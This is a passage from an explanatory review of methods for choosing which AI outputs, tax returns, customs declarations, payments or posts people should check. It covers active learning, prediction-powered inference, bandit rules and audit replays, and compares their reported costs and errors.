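where A is the apparent information about human preferences, D is the information about the judge's bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. Suppose D is 1 for two sets of pairs. The first has A = 1 and C = 0.9, and the second has A = 0.6 and C = 0.2. The first set looks better, but it provides only 0.19 units of useful information, against 0.56 for the second. The full method also gives more weight to errors that would change which answers the language model writes.

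Du and colleagues tested this on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used 17 AI judges, with 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels per trial. The table gives the average loss from acting on the learned preferences instead of a reference model of human preferences, and the share of new human choices that the learned model predicted correctly.

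| Rule for choosing judge labels | Loss (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Same method, ignoring overlap with bias | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Full method | 1.99 | 58.3% |

The full method's loss was 29% lower than that of the version that ignored the overlap, and was lower in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. Choosing the pairs with the highest entropy was worse than random selection and even worse than collecting no new labels, which is the clearest evidence in these experiments against combining a standard active learning rule with a biased judge. The full method's accuracy, however, was only about 0.1 points higher than with random selection.

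The method also needs an estimate of how the judge is biased. Du and colleagues obtained this from 8,575 earlier comparisons labeled by both people and judges, which they did not count in the budget. That is nearly 17 times the largest number of new human labels in any trial. In a simulation with less of this earlier data, the ranking reversed, and the version that ignored the overlap did better than the full method. The two were about equal when there were as many earlier examples as new labels, and the full method was ahead when there were twice as many. A team with a new judge and few human labels would therefore do better to start with a simpler rule and collect human verdicts on a random sample of the judge's labels.

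## Experiments on measuring AI quality with few human labels

Developers can also use human labels to measure a model's quality rather than to train it. A company may want to know how often its assistant is wrong in each of many categories, or which of two models people prefer. An AI judge can score every answer, and prediction-powered inference corrects those scores with a small set of human labels. Researchers have tested several rules for choosing which answers people should label.

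### Learning where labels are needed

Neyman's rule gives more labels to quantities whose verdicts vary more, but nobody knows that variation at the start. Ye and colleagues developed a rule that learns it while spending the budget. For each question, the rule has to learn the "rectification difficulty",

A = min over λ of Var(Y − λf),

where Y is a person's answer, f is the AI's prediction of it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the prediction. A is low if people's answers hardly vary, or if the predictions rise and fall with them.

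If a question has importance w and n labels, and another label on it costs c, that label reduces the total error by about wA/(cn²) per unit of cost. Since A is unknown, the optimistic rule replaces it with an upper confidence bound and labels the question with the largest estimated reduction per unit of cost. It then refits λ and updates its estimate of A.

Ye and colleagues prove that the rule's expected excess error over the ideal allocation, which is set with every A known in advance, shrinks in proportion to ln B/B², where B is the budget. The ideal allocation's error shrinks as 1/B, so going from 2,000 labels to 20,000 cuts the excess, as a share of the ideal error, by a factor of nearly eight. The proof covers averages of bounded answers, and it uses a different exploration bonus from the one they tested.

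The synthetic test simulated 100 questions 500 times and gave each rule 2,000 labels. The error expected from the number of labels each question received was 3.4% above the ideal for the optimistic rule, 6.9% for Thompson sampling, 9.0% for ε-greedy and 36.4% for an even split. The optimistic rule matched the even split's actual error with 18% to 23% fewer labels.

The real data came from a survey of over 2,000 people. GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers from a profile of that person. For 26 of the 68 questions, the best weight on the predictions was zero. The table shows how much the actual error exceeded the ideal allocation's error.

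| Labels | Optimistic rule | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| 2,000 | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| 3,000 | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| 4,000 | 3.8% | 8.9% |

The even split was better below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. From 2,000 labels on, the optimistic rule needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer labels for the same error.

The rule did badly at small budgets mainly because of the 25 yes-or-no questions. If the first few people all answer "no" to a question, the estimated variance drops, and the rule moves to other questions while its estimate for that one is still poor. A company that labels answers "faulty" or "sound" will probably have this problem more often, because all its questions are yes-or-no and faulty answers are probably rarer than the survey's minority answers. Ye and colleagues report that more exploration, or a more cautious variance estimate, reduces the problem.

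### Why the savings depend on uneven questions

With equal importance and costs, an even split's expected error exceeds the ideal by a fraction equal to the square of √A's standard deviation divided by its mean. In the earlier example of two streams with variances of 0.04 and 0.16, this is (0.1/0.3)², or 11%. Taking the square root greatly reduces the differences in A. The survey's hardest question was ten times as difficult as its easiest, but knowing the difficulties perfectly would have saved only about 9% of the labels at a budget of 2,000.

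Importance and cost also affect the ideal number of labels, which is proportional to √(wA/c). The differences reinforce one another if the hard questions are also important and cheap to label, but if the hard questions are unimportant, the differences cancel and an even split may be nearly ideal. When Ye and colleagues gave the survey questions invented weights, the optimistic rule's error was 3% to 15% below the even split's. With invented costs, it was 2% to 8% below. When difficulty, importance and cost varied together, the gap reached 40%. A company for which faults can do much more harm in some categories than in others therefore has more to gain than the survey result suggests, but it has to choose the weights itself.

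Learning how well the AI predicted the answers to each question contributed almost nothing to the survey's allocation. An ideal allocation based only on the variance of human answers would have had just 0.24% more expected error, because the AI's predictions removed a similar share of the variance from most questions.

The human answers were also noisy. When the same people answered the questions twice, their answers agreed 82% on average, on a scale that gives partial credit for close answers, while the AI's predictions agreed with their answers 76%. People also tended to be less consistent on the questions that the AI predicted poorly. Extra labels average out such noise, which helps to measure what people think, but they would not help to measure a fault rate if every reviewer overlooks the same bug.

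### Dividing a budget between an AI judge and people

Ye and colleagues assume that AI predictions are practically free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give the AI judge a price and ask how many answers to score and what share of them people should also check. If every answer has the same chance of a human check, the best share is

√((c_AI/c_human) × e/(V − e)),

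where V is the variance of the human verdicts and e is the AI's mean squared error, which for yes-or-no verdicts is how often it is wrong. If the formula gives more than 1, people should check everything and the AI judge is not worth using.

With a fault rate of 20%, V is 0.16. At the earlier example prices of $0.01 for an AI score and $0.20 for a human review, the formula gives the following results.

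| AI judge's error rate | Share that people check | Cost for the same precision, against human review alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 22% |
| 4% | 13% | 48% |
| 8% | 22% | 75% |
| 15.3% or more | 100% | 100% |

$100 pays for 500 human verdicts. With an AI judge that is wrong 4% of the time, the same money pays for about 2,800 AI scores and 360 human verdicts, which together give an estimate as precise as 1,040 human verdicts would. An AI judge that is wrong 16% of the time saves nothing in this setting.

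A more refined policy checks an answer with probability proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on it, and always checks answers above an uncertainty threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this by estimating how often people prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For a typical error of five percentage points, the policy needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive rater alone. This saving may not carry over to human labels, because the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten Gemini evaluations and the cheap one was a small model trained to imitate Gemini.

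The researchers also used real human labels of whether a system's answer was correct and whether its source supported it. On this data, varying the probability of a human check from answer to answer was hardly better than using the best fixed probability, because the AI's estimated uncertainty varied little. Calculations using the AI's true errors showed that much larger gains were possible, so the main weakness is how poorly the AI's uncertainty estimates predict its errors. When there was no similar past data for setting the policy, the researchers had people label the first 200 answers, and the improvement was smaller.

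### Sorting answers by AI score

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez et al., 2024) sorts answers into groups before drawing the sample, typically ten groups by AI score. Each group gets its own weight λ on the AI's predictions. This helps when the AI scores one group too high and another too low, since a single correction would fit neither. One version also gives more labels to large groups and groups where the AI's predictions seem uncertain.

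On 2,727 machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings used this way gave a confidence interval about as narrow as 600 ratings alone. The method did no better than ordinary prediction-powered inference in a simulation where the groups were alike. Its confidence intervals are guaranteed only for large samples, which is a drawback for a method meant to save labels.

Most of the gain may come from sorting answers by AI score. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods with a simple baseline that sorts answers into ten bins by AI score, has people label the same share of each bin, and averages the human verdicts, weighting each bin by its size. The experiments simulated labeling with existing human labels from three sets of preference comparisons and from AttributedQA, in which 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions and people judged whether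 the cited evidence supported each answer. In the main tests, each method could use a quarter of the labels.

On the preference data, sorting into bins cut the mean squared error by 7% to 38%. The best possible linear correction with AI scores then removed only another 1% to 3.5%, or at most 5.3% on AttributedQA, because the binning had already used most of the information in the scores.

Giving more labels to the bins where the AI seemed unsure was riskier. On AttributedQA, its effect on the error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. It helped when the bins that lost labels contained no variation. In one of the worst cases, the rule cut the top bin from 25 labels to five because the AI was nearly certain about the answers there, but people had approved only 77% of them.

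Liu and colleagues also tried learning the allocation from a first round of human labels. A compromise between the learned allocation and one based on AI scores had lower error than the score-based allocation for 17 of the 19 systems, but for only one of eight preference tests. The compromise's nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. With the learned allocation alone, coverage fell as low as 75%, partly because the first-round labels in some bins happened to vary less than the bin as a whole.

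The robust version of active inference beat the same procedure with random selection for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple binned average for only four, so its measured advantage depends heavily on the baseline. Liu and colleagues, who ran the comparison, recommend starting with the binned average, and a team without past labels from a similar task has little reason to do otherwise.

### Ranking models

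Measuring systems more accurately does not always help to find the best one. In the same experiments, allocating labels by the AI's uncertainty reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems. But with 100 labels per system, this method picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% when equal numbers of labels came from each bin. Choosing a winner depends on the differences between a few close competitors, so measuring the other systems more accurately does not help.

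Public rankings have the same problem at a larger scale. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that, on the public ranking site Arena in October 2026, the data for the top math model were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29. Ranking platforms may adaptively choose which models to compare in order to separate models of similar quality, place new models quickly or show users good answers.

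How votes are divided among pairs of models can change the ranking. Suppose people prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. With equal votes on every pair, the three models tie. If nearly all the votes are on A against B and B against C, the usual scoring formula puts A first and C last, and more votes in the same proportions will not correct this. The formula assumes that one score per model explains every preference. No set of scores can fit this cycle, so the formula fits the pairs with the most votes most closely.

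Sargent and colleagues correct for this with inverse probability weighting and add an AI judge's predictions for prompts nobody voted on. In large samples, this is at least as precise as using the votes alone. The platform needs less random sampling when the judge is better, but it always needs some unless the judge is perfect. The method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments, which used no live votes.

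*Inclusion Arena* (2025) describes a platform that collects votes inside real apps. A new model first plays a series of matches against the model in the middle of its possible range of ranks. If each round halves the range, six rounds can place it among 64 models, though a chance result in an early round could put it in the wrong half. After that, the platform pairs only models with similar ratings, which makes each vote more informative if the scoring formula is right. But because models with very different ratings are never paired, weighting the votes cannot correct the ranking if the formula is wrong.

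A single ranking also doesn't show what each model is good at. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, look for every model that no other model beats on all objectives. Their method compares each undecided model with random opponents on each objective, and stops sampling a model once its status is clear. In replays of three Arena datasets, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. With 20 models, three objectives and a 5% chance of error, however, the guarantee under default settings still requires about 1,400 comparisons per model and objective before the method can rule out a model that trails another by 25 percentage points on every objective.

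### Judges that pass on uncertain cases

An AI judge can also keep the verdicts it is confident about and pass on the rest. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes two such methods, Trust or Escalate and SCOPE, which guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people among the verdicts the judge keeps. To set the confidence threshold, a team needs human labels on a sample. Suppose the judge is at least 90% confident in 300 sampled verdicts, and people disagree with 18 of them. The team can then be 95% confident that the disagreement rate above that threshold is below 9%. A team that wanted at least 90% agreement could use this threshold, provided it chose the threshold before seeing these labels.

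Two measures describe how well this works: coverage, the share of cases that the judge keeps, and success rate, the share of repeated runs in which agreement reaches the target. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trained a separate estimator of the judge's confidence. On four datasets, this estimator met the target more reliably than the other confidence measures tested, with similar or higher coverage.

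The guarantee is harder to obtain when the judge must pick the best of several answers, because higher confidence may no longer mean higher agreement. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) restores this relationship by splitting the decision into two separately calibrated stages, and passes hard cases to stronger models.

A company could send these cases to people instead, but agreement on the easy cases does not predict how well reviewers would judge the hard ones. Some will be hard because people disagree about them. The guarantee also applies only to average agreement. If a judge keeps 10,000 verdicts and confidently approves ten dangerous answers among them, those mistakes lower its agreement by only 0.1 percentage points.

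### Checking only part of each item

A reviewer's time can also be divided within a single item. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI scores all ten, and people judge only a few. The rule for choosing those few favors aspects where human judgments vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict, and where that variation affects the paper's overall score. If the AI overrates every paper's clarity by the same amount, asking a person about clarity adds nothing, because a formula can subtract the error.

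They tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, by predicting each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale. GPT-5-mini's own overall scores were off by 1.87 points on average, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A formula fitted to its ten aspect scores was off by about 0.70 points, and one fitted to all ten human judgments was off by 0.48. Combining the AI's scores with only three human judgments also gave an error of about 0.48. With two other AI models, the same combination gave errors within 0.013 points of the error from all ten human judgments. Using two human judgments instead of three was nearly as accurate.

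This result is less impressive than it sounds. When limited to three aspects, the rule picked the same ones for every paper (evidence for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed list would have done as well. The human judgments also came from existing reviews, and an AI had extracted them from the same reviews whose scores the formula then predicted. A stricter test took the judgments from one reviewer and the score from the others. In that test, three aspects closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using the AI's scores alone and using them with all ten human judgments. Judging three aspects instead of ten would also take more than 30% of the time, because a reviewer still has to read the paper.

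The rule never selected ethics. At most 3.8% of reviews discussed it, so the human signal hardly varied and could do little to predict the average score. Tan and colleagues recommend always having a person check such aspects, which required one extra judgment per paper and barely changed accuracy. They also recommend full human reviews of a random sample.

Rules that minimize average error treat rare faults in much the same way. Suppose one answer in 10,000 in some category is dangerous. The variance of the verdicts is about 0.0001, so Neyman's rule gives this category one label for every 40 it gives an equally important category with a 20% fault rate. The first category would need 1,600 times the importance of the second to get as many labels. Even then, 1,000 labels would have less than a 10% chance of including a dangerous answer. If they included none, the company would estimate the rate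 at zero, an error of only 0.01 percentage points.

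## Audit records and deployed review systems

Tax agencies, customs offices and payment companies had to decide what to check long before language models existed, and some kept records complete enough to test allocation rules on. In a replay, researchers hide the known verdicts of past cases. They then run a rule on the cases, roughly in the order they arrived, and reveal the verdicts only for the cases it selects for checking. They can also count the faults the rule missed, which is rarely possible in a live system.

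### Tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. In a separate program, it audits returns that look likely to understate the tax owed. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one program could do both jobs.

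The study treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year, a selection rule received about 500 facts from each of more than 10,000 returns and chose 600 to audit. It then received the amount of the IRS's correction to each of the 600. The results came a year late, so the choices for 2008 relied on audits from 2006, and every rule had to choose at random in the first two years. After each year's results, the study also used the audits to estimate the average correction across all returns. The test was run 20 times, each time with a different random 80% of the returns.

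The greedy rule selected for audit the 600 returns with the highest predicted corrections. Other versions chose a share of the audits at random or added an optimistic bonus for returns with uncertain predictions. All of these versions estimated the average correction from the model's predictions for every return, audited or not.

Henderson and colleagues' own rule, adaptive bin sampling, makes its choices random so that inverse probability weighting can produce the estimate. It can first take a few returns with the highest predictions outright. In one version, it then turns every other predicted correction r into a score,

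1/(1 + e^−α(r − κ)),

where κ is the 600th-highest prediction. A large α gives nearly all the weight to returns above κ, and a small α makes the scores almost equal. The rule sorts the returns into bins with similar scores. For each audit it draws a bin, with probability proportional to the bin's average score, and then picks a return from that bin at random.

Suppose 10,000 returns fall into bins of 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000, with average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The bins get about 60, 180 and 360 of the 600 audits. An audited return in the lowest bin had a 1% chance of selection, so it counts as 100 returns in the estimate, while one in the top bin had a 36% chance and counts as 2.8. The rule can also guarantee each bin a minimum share of audits.

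The table shows the money recovered over the nine years and the error in the estimated average. Bias is the average error across the 20 runs, and spread is the standard deviation across those runs. The total error is about √(bias² + spread²).

| Rule and source of the estimate | Recovered | Bias | Spread | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, model | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% |
| Optimistic, model | $42.4M | 15.3% | 9.4% | 18% |
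| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31% |
| Greedy with a random share, model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Greedy with a random share, random audits only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive bins, set for precision | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% |

Every focused rule recovered more than three times as much as random audits. The confidence intervals for the focused rules overlap, so their order in the table means little. The focused rules also audited fewer honest people. About 53% of random audits led to a correction of less than $200, compared with 37% to 39% of audits under the focused rules in the table.

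Greedy choice did well here without deliberate exploration, as Bastani and colleagues' theory would predict for varied cases. Tax returns differ a great deal, and the mix changed from year to year. But the rule could audit about 6% of the available returns, while the IRS handles more than 200 million returns a year. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy choice may explore too little in a larger population.

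The optimistic rule selected higher-income people for audit than the greedy rule did, yet recovered no more money. Predictions for high incomes are noisier, and the optimistic rule apparently counted this noise as uncertainty that more audits could reduce. BALD is designed to avoid this mistake.

The best design in the table for estimating the average is greedy choice with about 10% of audits picked at random and a model-based estimate. Its total error is 10%, lower than that of 600 random audits, because the model also uses data from earlier years. The unbiased design that does best on revenue has three times that error, which is also larger than the error of plain greedy choice.

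An agency may still have to use an unbiased method. US law requires many federal agencies to estimate their improper payments, and government guidance from 2018 called for statistically valid, meaning unbiased, estimates. Later guidance gave agencies more discretion, but Henderson and colleagues report that unbiasedness remains a priority at the IRS.

The requirement makes sense even apart from the law. Averaging nine independent estimates with a spread of 31% reduces the spread to about 10%, but a bias of 16% in the same direction every year stays at 16%. Weighting avoids this bias. The bias was measurable in the replay only because the data included the true average. An agency that relied on the model in practice would not know how large the bias was, and could mistake a change in the bias, caused by changes to the tax code or the model, for a change in evasion.

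Still, a figure that is typically off by 31% is not much use for a single year. Zrnic and Candès' active inference, which combines a model's predictions with weighted human verdicts, might reduce the error. The replay did not test it, though Henderson and colleagues suggest that a model could help reduce the spread of their estimates. They also found that Thompson sampling is hard to combine with weighting. In a second test, on income data from a census survey, they simulated Thompson sampling's choices 1,000 times at each step to estimate the selection probabilities, and about three-quarters of the estimates were zero.

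### Customs declarations

Exploration can matter more in customs than in tax audits, because trade can change much faster than the population of taxpayers, which stays fairly similar from one year to the next. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses import records from three African countries, called M, N and T. Customs officers there had inspected nearly every item, so the records contain almost all the inspection results.

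The replay started with a month of labeled data and cut the share of items inspected from 100% to 10% over several weeks. One rule always selected the items most likely to be fraudulent. The other selected 90% of its items that way and the remaining 10% at random. Both retrained their model every week. The table gives the extra duty each rule collected near the end of the run, as a share of what a perfect choice of items would have collected.

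| Country | Imports on record | Fraud rate | No exploration | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 60% | 62% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83% | 84% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 16% | 57% |

Giving up a tenth of the inspections did not reduce revenue in M and N, and it more than tripled revenue in T, where trade had shifted a great deal. For one type of goods in T, a country that had supplied little in 2015 became the main source within a few years.

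The rule without exploration kept selecting familiar importers. In T, it made about 411,000 inspections but covered only 1,392 importers. Kim and colleagues found that the mixed strategy's 41,100 exploratory inspections reached 8,744 importers. Those inspections accounted for only about 2% of the fraud the strategy found, so their value lay in the training data they provided. About 30% of the items the mixed strategy then chose as suspicious were fraudulent, compared with about 12% of those inspected under the rule without exploration.

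Under the mixed strategy, one importer brought in 59 shipments over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, without being inspected. An exploratory check then found a fraud, and the retrained model caught later ones. The rule without exploration never caught this importer.

Such a discovery would take longer at an AI company with a small review budget. Exploration in the replay covered about 1% of all items, which gives a 45% chance of checking at least one of 59 shipments. If the company used 50 of its 500 daily checks on answers drawn at random from 100,000, each answer would have a 0.05% chance of being checked. A user, topic or software tool that produced 59 answers would have about a 3% chance of having at least one of them checked.

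Using active learning to choose the exploratory items made little difference. Kim and colleagues tried three methods that favor uncertain and varied items, and in T these raised the share of achievable revenue from 56.7% to at most 57.7%. They recommend that customs offices begin with random exploration, which needs no extra computing.

### How much to explore

Kim and colleagues found that the best share of exploration after 120 weeks was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, therefore built a rule that adjusts the share over time. They added a fourth country, C, and used a different fraud model. Inspections covered 2% of items in M and 10% in the other countries.

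The rule combines a bandit with a drift score. The bandit is a variant of EXP3 whose 21 options are exploration shares from 0% to 100%, and its reward depends on how the latest inspections compare with earlier ones. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the incoming declarations with those of the previous four weeks, based on how far the points in one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other. The bandit may choose only shares within 25 percentage points of the drift score. If the score is 0.3, for example, it chooses a share between 5% and 55%.

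The next table shows the share of achievable revenue collected in the last six months of each replay.

| Country | Best fixed share | No exploration | Best fixed share's revenue | Bandit alone | Drift score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10% | 11% | 64% | 47% | 57% | 57% |
| C | 20% | 29% | 38% | 24% | 36% | 37% |
| N | 0% | 78% | 78% | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| M | 0% | 97% | 97% | 84% | 74% | 89% |

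In T, the rule without exploration ended up barely better than random inspection, which brought in 10%. A different model had also failed there in the earlier replay, so the cause was probably the narrow choice of items rather than the particular model. In C, greedy choice did best until 2018, when trade patterns began to shift, and 20% exploration did best after that. A team that tested exploration only in the first two years would have concluded that it wasn't worthwhile.

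The combined rule did well in all four countries but never matched the best fixed share, which the researchers could identify only afterward. Most of its success in T, C and N came from the drift score. The bandit alone did worse than no exploration in three of the four countries, perhaps because it had 21 options and received feedback on only one at a time. The drift score is probably the right starting point for adjusting exploration automatically.

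That score is based only on the declarations, though, so it can't detect a change in which of them are fraudulent. Similarly, if an update to an AI assistant caused it to make more mistakes while answering on the same topics in the same style, the score would hardly change.

Too little exploration lost more than 50 percentage points of achievable revenue in T, while the combined rule's unnecessary exploration lost 8 points in M and 3 in N. These results favor a fixed random share of around 10% for a team that doesn't know whether its faults will drift.

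### Card payments

Replays on card fraud data give exploration much less support. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) used 12 million transactions from 60 days, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Investigators could check only 100 of roughly 200,000 transactions a day, a budget ten times tighter than the AI company's. The baseline always checked the 100 riskiest transactions. Replacing five of them with random ones made fraud detection significantly worse.

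The small number of random checks and the short period probably explain this result. Five checks a day for 60 days make 300 checks, which should find less than one fraud on average at a fraud rate of 0.2%, so exploration had almost no chance of discovering anything. Two months also leave less time for drift than the four or five years that the customs records cover.

The best strategy used no exploratory checks. Instead, each day it added 1,000 random unchecked transactions to the training data, all labeled as genuine. About two of them would have been fraudulent, but the other 998 gave the model examples of ordinary payments, which the riskiest cases could not provide. The share of frauds among the 100 riskiest transactions rose by about 6% relative to the baseline. This method depends on faults being very rare. If 6% of an assistant's answers were faulty, 60 bad answers a day would enter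 the training data labeled as sound, including any with a new kind of fault.

In *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, Marfaing and Garcia (2018) interpret European data protection law as requiring a person to verify a suspected fraud before a company can act against the customer. A better classifier is therefore useful only if it increases the number of fraudulent cases among those sent to people. They tested rules for choosing cases on three fixed datasets, including one of 284,807 card transactions, and let several of the rules explore for the first 100 checks. Those rules fell behind at the start, and the exploration never improved their later results. Because each dataset was a fixed pool, later cases could not differ from earlier ones, and exploration was less useful than in country T.

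In *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, Soemers and colleagues tested a bandit on transactions whose patterns can change over time. They grouped transactions with similar expected rewards and let the bandit choose among the groups. It beat commonly used models that do not update as new data arrives, especially when the data drifted. Part of the data came from a simulator in which fraudsters changed their behavior to avoid detection, so the result depends partly on the researchers' assumptions about how fraudsters adapt.

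The replays suggest that exploration helps when the faults change and the budget is large enough for random checks to find some of them. AI assistants probably meet the first condition, since developers update them often and users keep finding new uses for them. With 50 random checks a day, the company would find about three faults a day if 6% of answers were faulty, but only one every 20 days if the rate were 0.1%. Payment companies can rely on cardholders to report many of the frauds that the company did not check, but an assistant's users may never notice a wrong answer.

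### What a replay leaves out

A replay assumes that importers would have behaved the same way under any inspection rule. The importers in the customs records faced near-total inspection. If the office cut inspections to 10%, some honest importers might begin to cheat, and existing cheats might become bolder. The replay therefore measures how well a rule finds the fraud that people committed when they expected an inspection. Henderson and colleagues also leave out deterrence, because modeling it would take strong assumptions about what taxpayers know about their chances of being audited.

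Testing a rule on past records also means treating the original verdicts as correct. Henderson and colleagues note that even the detailed random audits may miss misreporting by people with high incomes. A rule that chose those returns would get no credit for evasion the auditors missed. Similarly, a replay on AI answers would credit a rule only for finding mistakes that reviewers noticed.

Cost is the main obstacle to replays on AI outputs, because a replay also requires verdicts on the items the rule does not choose. At the earlier example price of $0.20 a review, a 60-day replay of all the company's answers would cost $1.2 million. The company could instead treat a random sample as the whole population, as Henderson and colleagues did. Labeling 10,000 answers would cost $2,000, and a rule could then pick 50 of them, which is the same half percent. But if one answer in 1,000 were faulty,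 the sample would contain only about ten faults, too few to tell whether a rule had done well by chance.

### Meta's review queue

A live trial avoids both the frozen behavior and the need to label everything. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a bandit that Meta uses to decide which posts people should review. At the end of 2021, about 15,000 reviewers were checking more than 2 million pieces of content a day.

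Meta has many risk models, each built to detect one kind of violation, and their scores are not comparable. A score of 0.8 for nudity may mean less than a score of 0.3 for hate speech. The bandit learns from reviewers' verdicts how severe posts with a given score turn out to be. For each risk model i and range of scores, it estimates a coefficient β and adds an upper confidence bonus u. The predicted severity of a post is

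the maximum over i of (βᵢ + uᵢ) × xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the score from risk model i. Suppose the nudity score is 0.8 with a coefficient of 2, and the hate speech score is 0.3 with a coefficient of 7. These give 1.6 and 2.1 if the bonuses are negligible. A new risk model gives the post a score of 0.5, and its coefficient is only 1 so far, but it has a bonus of 4. That gives 2.5, so the post gets its priority from the new model. After enough reviews the bonus shrinks, and the new model keeps its influence only if the posts it flags really are severe.

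This helped Meta respond to sudden changes. After the final of the 2021 European football championship, racist comments about Black players used emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Staff quickly wrote a risk model for those emojis in posts about football, and the bandit could learn how much weight to give it. The bandit updates its coefficients every five minutes and gradually discounts old verdicts. Posts then wait in a queue ordered by how fast their expected harm is growing.

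Meta compared the bandit with its previous system in an internal trial in August 2021. Reviewers handled 963,908 jobs chosen by the bandit and 1,184,526 chosen by the old system. The bandit increased a measure called integrity value by 13%, with a wide 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 25.2%. Such trials are also hard to control because the same Facebook reviewers can work on several queues, so a change to one queue can affect another (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021, *QUEST*).

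According to Avadhanula and colleagues, the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the bandit. That is about 390 full-time jobs, or less than 3% of 15,000 reviewers. This increase seems too small to produce a 13% gain across the whole operation, because extra reviews normally go to less urgent posts. The 780,000 hours may therefore cover only part of the operation.

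It isn't clear how much of the gain came from exploration. The old system ranked posts with one general model, while the bandit combined many specialized ones, adjusted their scores and updated them continuously. The replays on tax returns and card payments give some reason to expect that a greedy rule with the same risk models and updates might have done nearly as well, but the trial did not include one.

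The measure itself has a larger gap. The integrity value of a post is

(predicted future views + a constant) × severity,

and the system's total is the sum over all posts sent for human review. A violation that nobody reviews adds nothing to the total and takes nothing away. If a new kind of abuse spread without triggering any risk model, integrity value would not register it. The bandit would not find it either, because a bonus multiplied by a score of zero is still zero. Its exploration covers the posts that some risk model has already flagged.

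A random sample of all posts, weighted by views, would show whether people were seeing fewer violations. Henderson and colleagues suggest that their design would suit content moderation because a platform needs both to remove the worst posts and to know how common violations are. Avadhanula and colleagues report their result only in integrity value, which doesn't show how common violations are. The company with the AI assistant would have the same problem if it judged its allocation rule by the number of faults its reviewers caught.

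### Legal document review

Lawyers have a stronger reason to measure what they miss. In a civil lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the documents relevant to the case, and a large company can have millions of emails to search. *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes how lawyers use active learning for this search, a practice called technology-assisted review. It usually starts with a few documents that lawyers already know are relevant. A model trained on them selects the next batch, lawyers read it, and the model trains again on their judgments. Some teams repeat this until they have found enough relevant documents, while others stop training at some point and read down the model's final ranking. Among law firms that use machine learning, these methods have almost completely replaced training on random examples.

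The usual target is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review has found. Lawyers can't calculate it from the documents they chose to read, so they estimate it from a random sample. In one common check, called an elusion test, they draw the sample from the documents the review discarded.

Suppose lawyers read 100,000 of a million documents and find 8,000 relevant ones. They then read 1,500 random documents from the 900,000 discarded and find three that are relevant. Even this low rate, 0.2%, implies that the review missed about 1,800 relevant documents, so recall is about 82%. That estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three documents. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%, which puts recall between 60% and 96%.

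Yang and colleagues tested the method on content moderation, in a replay with 115,737 comments from Wikipedia discussions and 61,232 exchanges from the website ASKfm. They counted how many items people would have to read to find 80% of the offending ones. Active learning reduced this number by 20% to 55% compared with training on random examples. For a common type of offense, labeling the items with the most uncertain predictions worked best, because the highest-scoring items were too similar for the model to learn much from them. For rare offenses, labeling the highest-scoring items worked about equally well, since their predictions were also uncertain.

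These savings leave out the labeling needed to decide when to stop, which for rare faults can exceed the labeling needed for the search itself. The replay used the existing labels to calculate the true recall, but a real team would have to estimate it from a random sample. One type of personal attack appeared in 0.19% of the Wikipedia comments. A random sample would need about 53,000 comments, nearly half the collection, to include 100 examples of it, and would measure a recall of 80% only to within about 8 percentage points.

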